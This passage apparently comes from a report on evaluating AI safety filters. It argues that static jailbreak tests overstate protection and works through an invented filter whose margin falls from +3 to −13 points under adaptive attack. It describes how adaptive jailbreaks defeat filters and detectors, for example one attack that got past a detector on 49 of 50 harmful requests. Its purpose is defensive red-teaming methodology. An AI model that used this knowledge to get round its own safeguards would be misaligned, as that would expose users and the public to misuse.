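Outside government, GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* comes closer in some respects. The research organization recommends that developers report how easily attackers can bypass their safeguards, how the model performs when they do, and how often the safeguards block harmless prompts. It also asks developers to explain how they reassess safeguards when new findings emerge. The report outlines how evaluators might combine several results into one "safeguard level". This would be easier to compare across companies, but it could hide the order of moves unless the form came with it.

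Developers concerned about trade secrets can complete the form without sharing every detail of a safeguard. For example, a company can state that its testers had the filter's full design without publishing the design. UK AISI accepts that developers needn't share every detail with everyone.

### Choosing the order from deployment

Gilmer and colleagues argue that anyone who studies a set of rules for security reasons should give at least one convincing example of a real situation where the rules apply. For a deployed defense, four facts usually determine which rules apply.

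The most important question is whether the company can recall the defense. If it can't, as with released weights or watermarked pictures that other people have copied, the defense should get no credit for later repairs, and the test should use adaptive attackers with a generous budget.

Even if the company can recall the defense, the test still needs adaptive attackers when real attackers can query the defense or buy the same product to practice on. Otherwise, testers may treat the two sides as moving at the same time. An example might be a custom filter inside one firm's mail system that never tells senders what it blocked. Following Kerckhoffs's principle, the testers should still know the design, but they don't need feedback from the defense.

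A company that hosts its defense regains the last move only if it detects failures. Testers can measure detection by attacking from ordinary accounts without telling the staff who watch for attacks.

Finally, the company has to repair the system faster than attackers can reuse a successful attack. It should compare the time from the first successful attack to a working fix with the time an attacker needs to do harm. Gilmer and colleagues describe a person who alters the video of a pay-per-view boxing match to get past an automated copyright filter and streams it to people who haven't paid. A fix the next morning is too late, because the match is over. The same fix might be fast enough against a spammer who needs a week of clicks.

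GovAI recommends a separate report for each major deployment configuration, because a developer may offer one model with different safeguards on different platforms. The order of moves can also differ between configurations, so each one needs its own form. If a company doesn't know one of the four facts, it should assume the answer that favors the attacker until it has measured that fact.

### Correcting a reported 2 percent

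The invented company described earlier has a chatbot filter that let through 20 of 1,000 published jailbreak prompts, so it reports an attack success rate of 2 percent. It can tolerate an attacker achieving 5 percent of the harmful goals on its list, so it reports a safety margin of +3 points.

The first problem is that the 2 percent is a share of prompts, while the tolerance is a share of goals. The 1,000 prompts cover 100 goals, ten prompts each, so the 20 successes could belong to between two and 20 goals. Suppose the company's records show that they belong to four. The static rate per goal is then 4 percent, and the margin is +1 point.

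The next step is to identify the order of moves the test assumed. The defender moved last in the test, because its engineers had tuned the filter on some of the prompts, but in deployment the attacker moves last. Even an attacker with no new ideas can benefit by sending the 1,000 old prompts in random order. Finding one that works will take about 48 tries on average, and the attacker can then reuse it until the company blocks it.

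If nobody has run an adaptive test, a reader can conclude only that the margin is at most +1 point, apart from sampling error, and could be anywhere below that. The limit holds because attackers who can adapt can also send the old prompts. Even so, this limit can be enough to reject a defense. If the 20 successes had belonged to nine goals, the filter would have missed its target by at least 4 points, and the company would know without an adaptive test that the filter had failed.

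Now suppose an outside team did run an adaptive test. It knew the filter's design, could make 200 queries per goal, and achieved 18 of the 100 goals. The margin is −13 points. With only 100 goals, the true rate for this kind of attack could plausibly be anywhere from 12 to 27 percent, but the filter fails throughout that range. A better search might succeed more often.

The company replies that it patches every jailbreak within 24 hours. If the reader accepted this without evidence, the rate after a day would be zero and the margin +5 points. To measure how well the company patches, the team keeps using its 18 successful attacks from ordinary accounts for a week. The company notices and blocks 12 of them. The team then searches again, as a real attacker would, and gets past five of the new blocks. At the end of the week, the team can still achieve 11 of the 100 goals, so the margin is −6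 points.

| Basis for the invented filter's margin | Attack success rate | Margin at 5% tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| Old prompts, counted by prompt | 2% | +3, as reported |
| Old prompts, counted by goal | 4% | Unknown, at most +1 |
| Adaptive test, before repair | 18% | −13 |
| Adaptive test, after a week of repair and new attempts | 11% | −6 |

If a single answer can do serious harm, the right margin is −13 points, because the attacker has the answer before any repair. If the harm takes more than a week of continued help, −6 is more appropriate. The company could defend a statement like this one:

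*An outside team that knew the filter's design and could make 200 queries per goal achieved 18 of 100 harmful goals. After a week of repairs and new attempts, 11 were still within reach. With a tolerance of 5 percent, the margin is −13 points if one answer does harm, and −6 if harm takes longer than a week. This result lapses if we change the model, the filter or its threshold.*

### Why there is no conversion factor

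Multiplying static rates by a fixed number can't replace an adaptive test. A static test measures L(d, a) for the attacks it includes, while an adaptive test searches for the attack with the highest L(d, a). If both count success in the same way, the static result implies only that the highest rate is at least as large. For example, two filters could each let through 2 percent of the attacks in a static test, even though a new attack succeeds 2 percent of the time against one and always against the other.

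The measured gaps vary accordingly, from 14 points for SecAlign++ to 94 for MetaSecAlign. PIGuard and AttriGuard both had static rates of zero, so multiplying those rates by any factor still gives zero.

Averaging such gaps wouldn't help much, because they come from different benchmarks, budgets and attackers, and from defenses that somebody chose to attack. For a similar reason, Jia and colleagues decline to pool results from different protocols in their review of synthetic media. Their review also shows how much the effect of a single change in conditions can vary between detectors, even when no attacker designed the change to fool them. On one benchmark, a detector of AI-generated images that uses texture statistics had an overall accuracy of 75.4 percent and scored 79.5 percent on re-digitized images, such as photographs of a screen. A detector that uses reconstruction error had an overall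 accuracy of 79.4 percent but scored only 1.4 percent on the re-digitized images.

A standard factor would also be easy to game. If evaluators agreed to multiply static rates by ten, a company could halve its corrected rate by training the filter on half of the prompts that still got through, even though attackers who write their own prompts might succeed as often as before.

Most of the 12 defenses that Nasr and colleagues tested failed, so it is reasonable to expect the next one to fail too. A company can restrict access on that basis. But this expectation is a judgment about defenses in general, and an evaluation should report it separately from the measured margin.

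### Limiting the claim instead

Researchers whose defense fails an adaptive test can still make a narrower claim. Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026), in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, built a detector that learns only from safe examples. It groups these examples by the patterns they produce inside a language model and flags anything too far from the nearest group. On Llama-3-8B, it rated an unsafe example as more unusual than a safe one about 94 percent of the time. When set to flag 5 percent of safe examples, it caught 46 percent of unsafe ones.

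The team then ran a published adaptive jailbreak against the protected model. The attack succeeded on 49 of 50 harmful requests, and the detector flagged none of them. Chen and colleagues explain that the defense is fixed first and the attacker moves second, so they claim only to detect "new, non-adaptive unsafe inputs". The two sets of results are compatible because a detector can rank fixed examples well even if an attacker can find inputs that stay below its threshold.

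This is a good example of an honest scope statement, but it may still be too broad. The attack adapted to the language model's refusals but didn't use the detector's score, so it was non-adaptive with respect to the detector, which still missed it. The detector doesn't miss every such attack, since it did well on a static collection that included attacks optimized against the same language model. A more precise claim would name the kinds of non-adaptive attack the detector can catch.

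The statement is also easy to miss because it is in an appendix and the abstract doesn't mention it. It would be more useful next to the headline score.

The same paper shows why a reporting form should include the threshold. The detector's false-alarm rate on two kinds of harmless text it hadn't learned from ranged from 12 to 92 percent, depending on the language model. Adjusting the scores with a small labeled sample cut the rate to at most about 4 percent. Chen and colleagues warn that an operator faced with false alarms may loosen the threshold, which also lets more unsafe inputs through. The defense in use would then differ from the one tested.

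### Where a static test is enough

Static tests work well when nobody is responding to the defense. Ordinary users who trigger a failure by accident aren't searching for it, so a random sample of their requests gives a fair estimate of how often it happens. If a company checks 3,000 randomly sampled requests and finds no failures, it can be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below about 0.1 percent. The estimate holds only while people use the system in much the same way.

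Fixed attack sets are also good for regression checks, in which a developer makes sure that an update hasn't undone earlier repairs, because the attacks are the same before and after the update. Suppose an update to the invented filter blocks three of the 20 prompts that used to get through, but lets through 18 that the filter used to block. The number getting through rises from 20 to 35. If the update had made no real difference, a split at least as uneven as 18 to three would occur only about once in 700 tests. The same totals from two different sets of 1,000 prompts would be much weaker evidence, since chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about once in 25 tests.

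Unskilled misuse is a third case. Many people who want a harmful answer may just paste in a jailbreak they found online, and a static test on prompts now in circulation measures how often that works. Suppose a share u of the invented filter's attackers only copy old prompts, and the rest do as well as the outside team did before any repair. The average attack success rate per goal is then

4u + 18(1 − u) percent.

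This meets the 5 percent tolerance only if at least 93 percent of attackers are copiers. The company would need evidence for that share. It would also have to keep collecting new prompts for the test, because copiers can use a skilled attacker's jailbreak as soon as somebody posts it.
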